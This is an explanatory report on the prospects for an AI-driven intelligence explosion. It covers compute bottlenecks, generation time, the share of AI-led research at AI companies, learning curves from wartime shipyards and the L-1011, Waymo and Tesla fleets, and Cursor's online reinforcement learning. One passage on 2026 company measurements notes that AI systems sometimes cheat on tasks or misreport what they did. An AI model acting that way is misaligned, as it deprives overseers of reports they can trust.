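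Another estimate uses OpenAI's figures since late 2022 instead of counting papers. Each year, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency in language models improved about threefold. With the same weights for compute and people, the returns ratio is just under 1, even before the correction for fixed compute. This estimate leaves out research done elsewhere, including university work that OpenAI drew on.

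Another version of the objection is that limited compute puts a ceiling on the speed of progress. Economists have a formula for inputs that can only partly replace each other. Its key parameter, ρ, is negative when a shortage of either input limits how much the other can add. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, at which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. With equal weight on labour and compute, the formula gives a limit of 2⁵, or 32. At 30 times the speed, a year's software progress would still take only 12 days, so compute would have to limit research more tightly than this for the objection to rule out a dramatic speed-up.

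The simplest reply is that better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If a model needs half as much computing to train, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given size, so experiments don't become a bottleneck.

This reply works if small experiments are informative enough. But it fails if an idea has to be tested in a model nearly as large as the best one, because companies would use the same efficiency gains to build a more ambitious best model, and their chips could then run only about as many near-frontier tests as before. Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) tried to settle the matter with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two models of how far research labour can replace compute. Chan and colleagues take the limited data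 to mean that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they add that nobody knows whether experiments must grow that way.

The history of the companies gives the optimists some support. Their ratio of compute to staff has risen by orders of magnitude. If a shortage of either strictly limited what the other could contribute, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck by now. But the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run has changed much less than its total compute, so the past decade is a weaker test of the claim that such experiments are the scarce input.

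AI researchers might also choose their experiments better than people do, or get better at predicting from small tests what will work in large ones. Human researchers can already make some of these predictions from very small models. But the estimates of the returns ratio come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on the chips. The transformer, for example, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, the ratio could be lower than the historical estimates, even before any correction for experiments.

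Ho and Whitfill therefore suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group innovates. This would separate the effect of compute from the effect of talent, which company histories can't do because the best researchers tend to work where compute is plentiful. The experiment would be expensive, since testing whether an idea works at the largest scale requires a training run at that scale.

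### How long one trip round the loop takes

If Chan and colleagues' calculation continues past its tenfold speed-up, software quality reaches infinity less than two months later. The same happens eventually with any growth exponent above 1. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Chan and colleagues say this cannot happen in the real world.

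The calculation becomes doubtful well before that date. By the ninth doubling, it implies that software quality doubles in little more than two weeks, but a large training run takes three months or more. Companies can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, although nobody knows how much improvement that can produce.

The philosopher Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made this delay the subject of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Forethought published on 28 August 2026. Ord calls the time it takes to go round the loop once the "generation time". Gains arrive in steps, because an AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute anything. The growth equation instead treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately sped up the search for the next one.

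If each trip round the loop takes at least a month, there can be at most 24 trips in two years. Each trip adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite and growth has no vertical asymptote, whatever the growth exponent. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For instance, if each trip adds the square of A, the version in steps grows extremely fast but stays finite at every date, whereas the continuous equation reaches infinity on a definite date.

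For a vertical asymptote, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite time. Chalmers's AI designers, whose doublings all fit into four years, meet this condition because faster designers finish the next design sooner. If the trips instead take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though each trip is shorter than the last. The size of the gain from each trip matters little, and can even shrink, as long as the gains add up to an unlimited total.

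Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those changes will soon stop helping if the model stays the same. Designing a better pre-training method takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. Automation could greatly shorten these times, but each probably has a minimum.

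Ord therefore sketches an explosion in phases. At first, capability grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and the percentage growth rate rises. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth may settle into a new exponential at machine speed, and later level off near some upper limit. Even the steady phase could be alarming. If each generation took a month and doubled capability, capability would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, even if the growth rate never rose. Ord points out that research running at a constant ten times its human pace would also bring a decade of progress every year.

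The theorem rules out a vertical asymptote when the generation time has a minimum, but hardly anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. It doesn't show that recursive self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion, as Ord said in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded on 2 July 2026. For the next few years, the important question is how short the generation time can get, and Ord suggests that regulators require the leading companies to report theirs.

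### What AI companies measured in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing a large part of the work inside the companies that build it. Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. But writing code is only part of research, and Chan and colleagues note that AI that does well on coding benchmarks doesn't always make people more productive at real work.

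Anthropic's index of AI-led research is closer to the measure required for the growth equation. Anthropic reports that its model Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Chan and colleagues give the starting figure as 1% and date it to March. They describe AI-led research as work that AI completes on its own with only high-level human supervision. The rise is steep, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index is partly Claude's assessment of itself. Two of Chan's co-authors, Jack Clark and Anton Korinek, are affiliated with Anthropic, and another, Jakub Pachocki, works at OpenAI.

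Suppose the ratings are right and 26% of the index means 26% of the labour. If AI did its part instantly and people moved to the remaining 74%, the same staff would finish the same research only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to take over at least half of the work. AI could speed up progress more by doing useful research that nobody had time for before, but a jump from 1% to 26% doesn't by itself imply a jump in the speed of progress. In September, Anthropic reported that it had not found a sustained doubling of the pace.

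The remaining work may also be the hardest to hand over to AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they did, so somebody has to check their work. But Chan and colleagues cite one AI system that found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and another that wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshop standards can be somewhat lower than those of the conference itself.

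In July 2026, the economist Tom Cunningham and co-authors asked whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that AI could keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute. Chan and colleagues, who cite the analysis, say the productivity gains had not reached that threshold, though newer systems were probably getting close. Outsiders can't tell how close, because companies don't publish enough about how they divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.

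Forecasts of when AI will do the rest rely heavily on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every seven months at first, and about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues tentatively project that, if the faster trend continues, AI will be able to complete AI research projects that would take a person several months by mid-2028. Ord doubts that task length is the right measure for tracking an intelligence explosion. He argues that an AI could complete METR's tasks at any length without a mistake and still lack sample efficiency and continual learning, because the tasks don't test for them.

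## Wartime shipyards: does accumulated experience speed up its own growth?

The deployment route depends on how much AI workers improve with experience, and on whether the improvement brings in enough new work for them to keep improving. For human workers, economists have good data on the first question, mostly from factories and shipyards that built the same thing many times, but they know much less about the second.

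### Wright's learning curve

In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of aeroplanes against their place in the production sequence. Each time the total number built doubled, the labour needed for a plane fell by about the same percentage. In the standard version, which Hirschmann (1964) explains in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, the eighth plane takes 80% as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth takes 80% as much as the fiftieth. This is an 80% curve. Some economists call it a 20% curve, after the saving. The formula is

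L = A · E^(−b)

L is the labour that a plane takes, E is experience (the number of planes built so far), A is the labour for the first plane, and b measures how steep the curve is. On an 80% curve, b is about 0.32. If the first plane takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the eighth about 51,000 and the thousandth about 11,000. Over the next 1,000 planes, the labour per plane falls by only about 2,000 hours. If a factory builds planes at a constant pace, each doubling of the total takes twice as long as the last, so the factory learns more and more slowly.

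Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright didn't call his result a learning curve. Only one of Wright's three main explanations clearly describes an organisation learning, which is that workers became more proficient. The other two are that machine set-up time was spread over more planes, which lowers the average without any learning, and that better tooling let the factory use less skilled labour. Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences* that Adam Smith gave almost the same reasons for the efficiency of a pin factory in 1776. Smith attributed the gains to the scale of production rather than experience. The effects of scale and experience are hard to separate because the rate of output and the total built rise together in most factory data.

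Mishina tried to separate the effect of total past output from other influences at the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber. In September 1941 the plant delivered five planes, which took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316 hours. A simple learning curve fits this decline well, with labour per plane falling 27.9% each time total output doubled. When Mishina also accounted for monthly output and another feature of the production run, the saving per doubling fell to about 18%. In the fullest analysis, the effect of total past output was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

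These data are unusually informative because output depended less on costs during the war. In peacetime, a firm whose costs fall can cut its prices and sell more, so low costs can cause high output as well as result from it. During the war, the government decided how many bombers it wanted. Across American military products, experience seems to account for only about half of the fall in costs, and a steady trend over time for the rest.

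But for the same reason, we can't use the B-17 to test whether learning speeds up further learning. Monthly output rose from five planes to a peak of 362 because of government orders rather than Boeing's growing skill. When Boeing began converting the plant to a newer bomber and B-17 production fell, labour per plane rose again to 21,357 hours.

### Arrow's model of learning by doing

The economist Kenneth Arrow was the first to base a theory of economic growth on learning of this kind. Other models simply assumed that productivity rises over time, and Arrow called such trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance". One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per worker-hour rose by nearly 2% a year for 15 years without new investment.

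In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), Arrow measured experience by the total number of machines an economy has built. In his model, each new machine takes a little less labour to run than the one before, because its makers have learned from the earlier ones. The labour requirement falls along a curve like Wright's. A machine doesn't improve once it is in use.

Arrow deliberately measured experience by new machines. According to the commentary *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, he thought that people learn from new problems, not from repeating old ones. Each new machine creates new problems because it changes the conditions of production.

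The model has a feedback loop in which more machines raise output, and part of that output pays for further machines, which add to experience. But if b is below 1, the loop can't sustain a constant percentage growth rate by itself. In the long run, output grows at the workforce's growth rate divided by 1−b. On an 80% curve, if the workforce grows by 2% a year, output grows by just under 3%. If the workforce stops growing, output still rises, but by a smaller and smaller percentage each year.

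Arrow's result doesn't rule out rapid growth from deployment, because a workforce of AI copies could grow very quickly. But it implies that the speed would come mostly from adding copies. Learning would multiply the effect of adding them by about one and a half on an 80% learning curve.

### What the shipyards learned and what they lost

American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the war. Many yards worked from the same design, so economists can compare them. When a yard's total output doubled, its labour hours per ship fell by 12% to 24%.

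Part of that improvement came from better equipment. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) used National Archives records on the yards' investment and the quality of their ships. Accounting for investment lowered the estimated rate of learning, so older estimates had credited experience with some gains that came from machinery. The yards had also achieved some of their productivity gains by letting quality fall. An AI company could likewise overestimate how much its model had learned if it counted only how many tasks the model finished per hour.

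The yards shared much less of what they learned than AI copies might. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found that yards that started later were more productive from the beginning, so some knowledge did reach them. Once a yard was running, though, it didn't appear to benefit from what the others were learning.

Argote and colleagues also found that shipyards lost knowledge quickly. Their estimates imply that a yard that stopped building would keep only about 3% of its knowledge after a year. Such a large loss is hard to believe of people who have spent years in a trade. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) uses better data, accounts for the mix of ships each yard built, and finds a much lower rate of forgetting, possibly zero.

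Production of the Lockheed L-1011 airliner provides better evidence of forgetting. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses labour records for each of the 250 planes built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took only about a sixth as much labour as the first, but the hours per plane then rose and stayed high for years. An ordinary learning curve can't explain this increase, because it ties labour per plane to cumulative output, which never falls. Benkard also considered a strike, changes in input prices and the cost of adjusting production, but none explained the increase.

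Benkard's explanation was that Lockheed lost experience when production slowed and workers left. The union contract made this worse by letting senior workers claim better jobs that became vacant and take junior workers' jobs during layoffs. A single opening could therefore move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Letting experience fade each month in the learning-curve model cut its squared errors from 12.9 to 2.9. In Benkard's preferred version of the model, 61% of the company's experience remains after a year.

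At that rate of loss, a plant with constant output stops improving once its stock of experience equals about 25 months of production, because it then loses as much experience each month as it gains. It can improve further only by building faster. The same would be true of an AI model that kept learning new lessons but lost old ones at a steady rate.

Forgetting can also hide how fast people learn. After accounting for forgetting, Benkard found that doubling experience cut labour by 35% to 40%, about twice the saving on Wright's curve. An AI that learned like Lockheed's workers but never forgot would therefore improve faster than an ordinary learning curve suggests.

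### The same curve applied to AI copies

Nobody has measured a learning curve for a model whose copies pool what they learn across the economy. The calculation below only illustrates what Wright's curve would imply for such a model if a single curve covered all its work.

Let E be the number of tasks that all the copies have completed so far, with everything they learned pooled in one model. Output per hour, P, then rises along the learning curve:

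P = E^b

Better workers attract more work. Let the number of tasks that the copies complete each month rise in proportion to P^e. If e is 1, doubling output per hour doubles the amount of work they do. If e is 2, it quadruples it. Since each completed task adds to experience,

dE/dt ∝ P^e = E^(b·e)

The growth exponent is b·e. As in the equation for AI research, growth speeds up in percentage terms only if the exponent is above 1. With b at 0.32, this requires e to be above about 3.1.

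On an 80% curve, total experience has to grow about 8.6-fold to double output per hour. Each further doubling takes about 8.6 times as much new experience as the one before. For it to take less time as well, the copies together must do more than 8.6 times as much work per day as they did during the previous doubling.

| Response of deployment to output per hour (e) | Growth exponent (b·e) | Length of each doubling of output per hour compared with the one before | Time for an eightfold gain if the first doubling takes a year |
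|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.6 times as long | 84 years |
| 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 times as long | 24 years |
| 2 | 0.64 | 2.2 times as long | 7.8 years |
| 3 | 0.97 | 8% longer | 3.2 years |
| 4 | 1.29 | 46% shorter | 1.8 years |

If chips limit the number of copies, e is 1, because the same copies complete twice as many tasks when they work twice as fast. The next doubling still takes 8.6 times the experience and 4.3 times as long. To keep the doubling time constant, the company would have to run 4.3 times as many copies after each doubling, or more than 18 times as many after two. It would need to increase its number of chips by the same factor unless better software let each chip run more copies.

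The threshold for e depends heavily on the learning rate. On Mishina's simple curve for the B-17, e would only have to be above 2.1. Benkard's learning rates of 35% to 40% would lower the threshold to between 1.6 and 1.4, though those rates come from one airliner. If experience accounts for only half of the improvement in an 80% curve, b falls to 0.16 and e has to be above 6.2.

The wartime data don't show how strongly demand responds to better workers, because the government set the orders. Lockheed's experience suggests the response can be weak. It became about six times as efficient at building the L-1011, but it was competing with a very similar plane from McDonnell Douglas in a volatile market, and the programme lost several billion dollars. Greater efficiency may also lower prices only modestly. The labour needed to build a B-17 fell by almost 90%, but the price the government paid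 Boeing fell by 40%, mainly because most of the cost was materials.

AI labour might have a much higher e for a while. If customers trust a model to work alone only once it reaches a certain standard, a small improvement near that point could bring in much more work. But this can't go on for long within any one occupation. If AI's share of bookkeeping rises 8.6-fold, from 10% to 86%, another such rise would require far more bookkeeping than there is now. Deployment would have to spread into other occupations, or customers would have to find uses for work that nobody pays for today.

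### Where AI would differ from a shipyard

AI's clearest advantage over the shipyards would be that its copies could share what they learn. If sixteen equal yards had pooled everything they learned, each would have had sixteen times as much experience. On an 80% curve, that would have made output per hour about 2.4 times as high. On the same curve, each of a million copies that pooled their experience would be about 85 times as productive as a copy that had worked alone for as long.

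But pooling raises output per hour without changing the growth exponent. Going from one copy to a thousand multiplies output per hour by about nine, and so does going from a thousand to a million. This is the sort of power law Patel expected, and it fits a single large jump better than an explosion. The figure of 85 also assumes that the curve holds for 20 doublings, while the Boeing plant's entire output of nearly 7,000 B-17s covers fewer than 13.

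Forgetting could be much less of a problem for AI than it was for Lockheed. Lockheed lost experience when people left or changed jobs, but an AI developer can keep a copy of every version of a model. Training on new work can still overwrite old skills, as with the bookkeeping model that forgot how to do payroll. The developer could go back to a version that had the payroll skill, but that version would lack everything the model had learned since.

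Wright's curve measures the hours needed to build a known product. After three years, the workers in Seattle could build a B-17 in about a tenth of the time, but this didn't make them better at designing bombers. An AI could go through ten such improvements in every occupation and become extremely cheap to use without doing anything the best humans can't. To produce superintelligence, experience would also have to improve the quality of the work, which these studies don't measure.

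The biggest difference is that a shipyard builds one product, whereas an economy contains a huge variety of work. Late in the L-1011 programme, Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo hold. It built both versions in the same plants at the same time, yet Benkard estimates that only about 70% of the experience from one carried over to the other. He treats this as an upper limit on what would carry over between separate aircraft programmes.

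A model may transfer more of what it learns between jobs than a riveter can, since much of what it learns in one office job is about language, software and people in general. If it can't, adding every occupation's tasks into a single E exaggerates how much it learns. For example, a copy that starts work in plumbing would add a lot to E while barely improving the model's bookkeeping. Because AI would soon run out of room to grow within any one occupation, much of its growth would have to come from new occupations, where its past experience might help least.

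## Self-driving fleets: one model, many vehicles, pooled experience

Robotaxi companies already do for driving much of what Patel imagined for every occupation. Thousands of cars run the same driving software, the company collects data on what they encounter, and the next version learns from all of it. If a robotaxi handles a junction badly in Phoenix, the lesson can reach every car in Los Angeles, whereas the wartime shipyards hardly learned from one another once they were running.

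Waymo and Tesla are the main American examples. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It provides more driverless taxi rides than any other company in the country. Tesla started carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. It also sells cars whose software can steer and brake while the owner supervises.

### How Waymo turns bad driving into training data

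Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describe the company's training loop:

1. The cars record what their cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) pick up. Riders and local residents also send in feedback.
2. A program called the Critic searches the recordings for poor driving, which includes uncomfortable braking as well as traffic violations. Engineers concentrate on the most complicated cases.
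3. Other software labels the selected events, and Waymo generates a better way of handling each one.
4. Waymo retrains the driver on these improved examples. It trains very large "teacher" models first, then smaller "student" models that reproduce the teachers' behaviour and can run in a car.
5. The new driver goes through simulated traffic, and the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.
6. People decide whether to release it. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria, a steering committee and a safety board.

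Waymo also trains the driver by reinforcement learning in the simulator. The Critic reviews millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones, so nearly all of the practice happens in simulation. Road driving matters because it reveals situations that nobody thought to simulate.

Waymo pools recordings and trains on them centrally, so it never has to merge copies that have learned different things. This is close to the batch updates Millidge suggested, except that the cars learn nothing between releases. Driving also provides an unusually good reward signal, because a collision shows up in the sensor data at once, whereas a bookkeeping mistake might not be found until an audit a year later. Even so, Waymo considers a separate Critic essential, because without one the driver risks "grading its own homework".

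### Fleets and miles in late 2026

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, which attributes the plan to unnamed people familiar with it. By the end of June, Waymo had counted 271.3 million miles with no human driver, about 50 million of them in the previous three months. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites data from California's regulator showing 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September, though the cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

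Tesla's robotaxi fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles by early December, according to a crowd-sourced tracker cited in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. In Texas, Tesla overtook Waymo on the state register in November, with 1,507 vehicles to 1,321. But Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* notes that a registered car isn't necessarily carrying riders.

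The gap in miles is much wider. Tesla's robotaxis drove 3.1 million miles without a safety monitor between 22 January and 18 October, according to the company's first robotaxi safety report, which TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* summarises. Waymo had driven almost 90 times as many by June. The 10 million "autonomous miles" that Tesla announced in December may include supervised ones, as Kothari points out. Still, Tesla's total without a monitor doubled about every four weeks between late July, when it had reported only 380,000 miles, and mid-October.

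### How safe the cars are

In Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo adjusts the human figure for unreported crashes and where its cars drive, and uses public crash reports so that others can check the results.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found a smaller difference. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The study covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Austin was the only one of four cities where Waymo's cars did worse than people, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).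 Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Waymo's driving may have improved there, but we can't tell because the two analyses count different crashes.

Both comparisons are with the average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo (2026) estimates that 220 million miles is more than 250 human lifetimes of driving. That much pooled experience has produced a system clearly safer than the average person in the places it serves. Nobody has shown that it is far better than the best human drivers, which superintelligence would require even in this one job.

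Tesla's record is harder to judge. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 paid miles, almost all with a safety monitor in the car. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site Electrek of one crash per 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate. That comparison is unfair to Tesla, because robotaxi companies must report minor contact that human drivers often don't report. An earlier Electrek calculation used the same federal database for Tesla and Waymo, and found one crash per 62,500 miles for Tesla and one per 98,600 for Waymo. But Tesla's figure was based on only four crashes, so the difference could be chance. Tesla's figure also leaves out crashes that the monitors prevented, which Electrek had no data on.

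Tesla reports no injuries and no airbag deployments in its 3.1 million miles without a monitor, and estimates that human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes over the same distance. If the report is complete, a record that good is unlikely to be due to chance. But it doesn't show that Tesla has matched Waymo. At Waymo's injury rate, Tesla would have expected about two injury crashes, and would have had none about one time in eight by chance. Tesla also chose easier places to drive. In July, its service in several cities was limited to quieter districts outside the centre, according to The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. And as of February, Tesla had redacted its description of every crash in the federal database, according to EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026), while Waymo and other companies described theirs in detail.

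Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles in the third quarter of 2025 for cars driven by its software under the owner's supervision (Fortune, 2026). This rate measures the software and an attentive person together, so it is weak evidence of how safely the software would drive alone.

### Waymo's scaling study

How much does more driving data help? Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, studied this at Waymo with 447,000 hours of driving, or 5.6 million miles. Human safety drivers had driven all of it. The researchers trained 84 models of different sizes to watch five seconds of traffic and predict how the road users would move over the next 11 seconds. With the best mix of model size and data for each computing budget, the error followed

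L(C) = a · C^b + L∞

L is the prediction error, C is the computing used in training, and a and b are constants fitted to the results, with b negative. L∞ is the error that would remain however much computing the company used. Every tenfold increase in computing removes the same fraction of the error above L∞, so the gains keep shrinking in absolute terms. If b were −0.3, for example, each tenfold increase would halve the error above L∞.

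To make the best use of ten times as much computing power, Waymo would need a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as much driving data. Collecting more data without enlarging the model would therefore bring only part of the benefit. The floor on the model's error may reflect how unpredictable traffic is, but Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that their limited data and simplified description of each scene are partly responsible.

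The models also drove in simulation, and the larger ones failed in fewer scenarios. A failure meant causing a collision or making much more or much less progress than the human driver had made. Models score better on this measure by driving more like a person, so the study can't show whether more data would make them drive better than people. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the result suggests that more data and computing can improve real-world performance. That is plausible, but the tests were in simulation, and the researchers caution that they tested too narrow a range of computing to establish a scaling law for driving performance.

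In another experiment, the researchers trained models only on the other road users that Waymo's cars had recorded. Ten miles of this data taught a model as much about driving the Waymo car as two or three miles of recordings of the Waymo car itself. But each car sees many other road users, so a fleet can learn from far more driving than it does itself. AI office workers might likewise learn from the people they work beside.

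A human learns to drive with perhaps a few dozen hours of practice. Waymo's driver needs far more data, so it is nowhere near the human-like learner that Patel's argument begins with. Waymo can make up for this poor sample efficiency because all of its cars do the same job. That wouldn't work for the task in Patel's macrophage story, which no fleet could practise for hundreds of thousands of hours.

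### Does a larger fleet still help?

Waymo's cars now cover 5.6 million miles, the total distance in the scaling study, in about ten days. Ordinary miles are now plentiful, but most are uninteresting because cars spend much of their time going straight. Baniodeh and colleagues cite other research in which driving models improved significantly when rare situations made up more of the training data.

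A larger fleet helps mainly by finding such situations sooner. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo would encounter a once-in-10-million-miles event every two or three weeks. Tesla's cars would probably not have encountered one in their first 3.1 million miles without a monitor. But doubling Waymo's fleet would cut the wait to a little over a week, and the company would still have to work out how to handle the event. The long-tail argument about a million AI consultants also applies to self-driving fleets.

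Waymo's safety updates allow a rough test of whether the returns are diminishing. The percentages compare Waymo with human drivers, and each row covers all driverless miles up to that point.

| Miles analysed | Reduction in serious-injury crashes | Reduction in airbag crashes | Reduction in crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Waymo) | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| 220 million (Waymo) | 94% | 82% | 82% |
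| 271 million (Waymo) | 95% | 82% | 82% |

The figure for crashes with any injury hasn't changed. Because these are cumulative averages, a small recent improvement wouldn't show in them, but a large one would. If the injury rate had halved over the last 100 million miles, the overall reduction would have risen to about 85%. The figure for serious injuries did improve, but it is based on only about three serious crashes in total, too few to establish a trend.

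So Waymo's returns, measured by injuries, seem to have diminished, partly because other people cause many of the remaining crashes. Front-to-rear collisions make up 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes. According to Smart Cities Dive, the IIHS study found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. More experience can do little to stop a distracted driver from hitting a Waymo car from behind. Waymo also added new areas, including Atlanta, so its software may have improved without its average crash rate falling. A better test would follow successive versions of the software on the same streets and count only the crashes that the car could have avoided.

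### Does the company with the most miles lead?

Waymo has the most driverless miles and the largest driverless service, but it has so many miles partly because its service is so large, so this isn't much evidence that the miles produced its lead. Tesla has far more supervised miles, from the cars it has sold to the public. If the number of miles alone determined which company led, Tesla should have been ahead.

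Waymo argues that supervised miles are no substitute for driverless ones, because people and simulations may unconsciously smooth over situations a car has to handle alone. This argument has some merit, because when a person takes over, nobody finds out how the software's mistake would have ended. AI office workers would have the same problem if a supervisor corrected every draft before it reached a client. But the argument also suits Waymo, which has the driverless miles. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour its own head start. Supervised miles also clearly have some value, since the models in Waymo's scaling study improved on human-driven miles alone.

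Tesla's progress suggests that a latecomer can move faster than the pioneer did. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads, Kothari reports, while Tesla's robotaxis took about a year and a half if all of its 10 million count. But Tesla had already worked on driver assistance for years, so the comparison overstates its speed. Tesla also expanded much more slowly than Elon Musk had promised in 2025, when he said the service would be available to half of the US population by the end of that year. In July 2026, Tesla executives blamed local regulation and operational "kinks" as well as software, according to The Standard. More driving data would not solve all of those problems.

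### How much came from engineers and new designs?

Engineers kept replacing the software in self-driving cars, whereas Patel's argument does not depend on new algorithms. Waymo started with many small models, including one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green, and gradually moved to a few large ones. It also changed its training methods, using the teacher and student models and reinforcement learning in simulation.

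Some of the driver's knowledge comes from outside Waymo's fleet. One part of the system is a model trained using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI, which adds knowledge of the wider world. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Such fires are extremely rare in the driving data, but the model can recognise the danger and prompt the car to turn round or take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is clear.

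Tesla has bet even more heavily on design. It uses cameras without lidar or radar, and a single "end-to-end" network that turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* describes the next major version of Tesla's software as a new architecture with roughly ten times as many parameters. When Tesla's head of AI said in September that round-the-clock service was close, he tied it to technology planned for that version, not to a number of miles.

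To separate the effects of experience and design, a company would have to train an old design on today's data and today's design on the old data, then compare how the two drive. The scaling study comes closest, because it kept the basic architecture fixed while the models improved. But it increased model size, data and computing together, so its main result doesn't isolate the value of experience either.

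## Learning from live users: Cursor's coding model and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Waymo's cars don't learn between releases, and people decide when each release is ready. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has released new versions of some models several times a day, training each version on how programmers reacted to the previous one. This is closer to Patel's picture of learning on the job than Waymo's approach is, although Cursor's models did only one kind of work.

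### Tab, a model that has to be released in order to learn

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a small model that predicts what a programmer will do next. Tab makes a prediction whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If it is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025, so Cursor had a very large record of which suggestions programmers accept and reject.

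To learn from that record, Cursor had to turn it into a reward. Jain gives a simplified version. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

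A suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance earns 0.35 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model does best by showing nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. People at Cursor chose the numbers for both this simplified reward and the real one, which also depends on how long the suggestion is and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training then follows a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

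∇J = E[∇log π(a|s) · R(s,a)]

J is the average reward, s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the model's action, and π(a|s) is the probability that the model takes that action in that state. R is the reward, E is an average over many cases, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights. Training makes an action more likely if it earned a positive reward and less likely if it earned a negative one.

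The average has to be over the current model's actions. Once the weights change, the old reactions are to a different model, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect fresh ones. Each release of Tab is therefore a step in its training, whereas Waymo releases a model at the end of training. Each step took 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab would have handled roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

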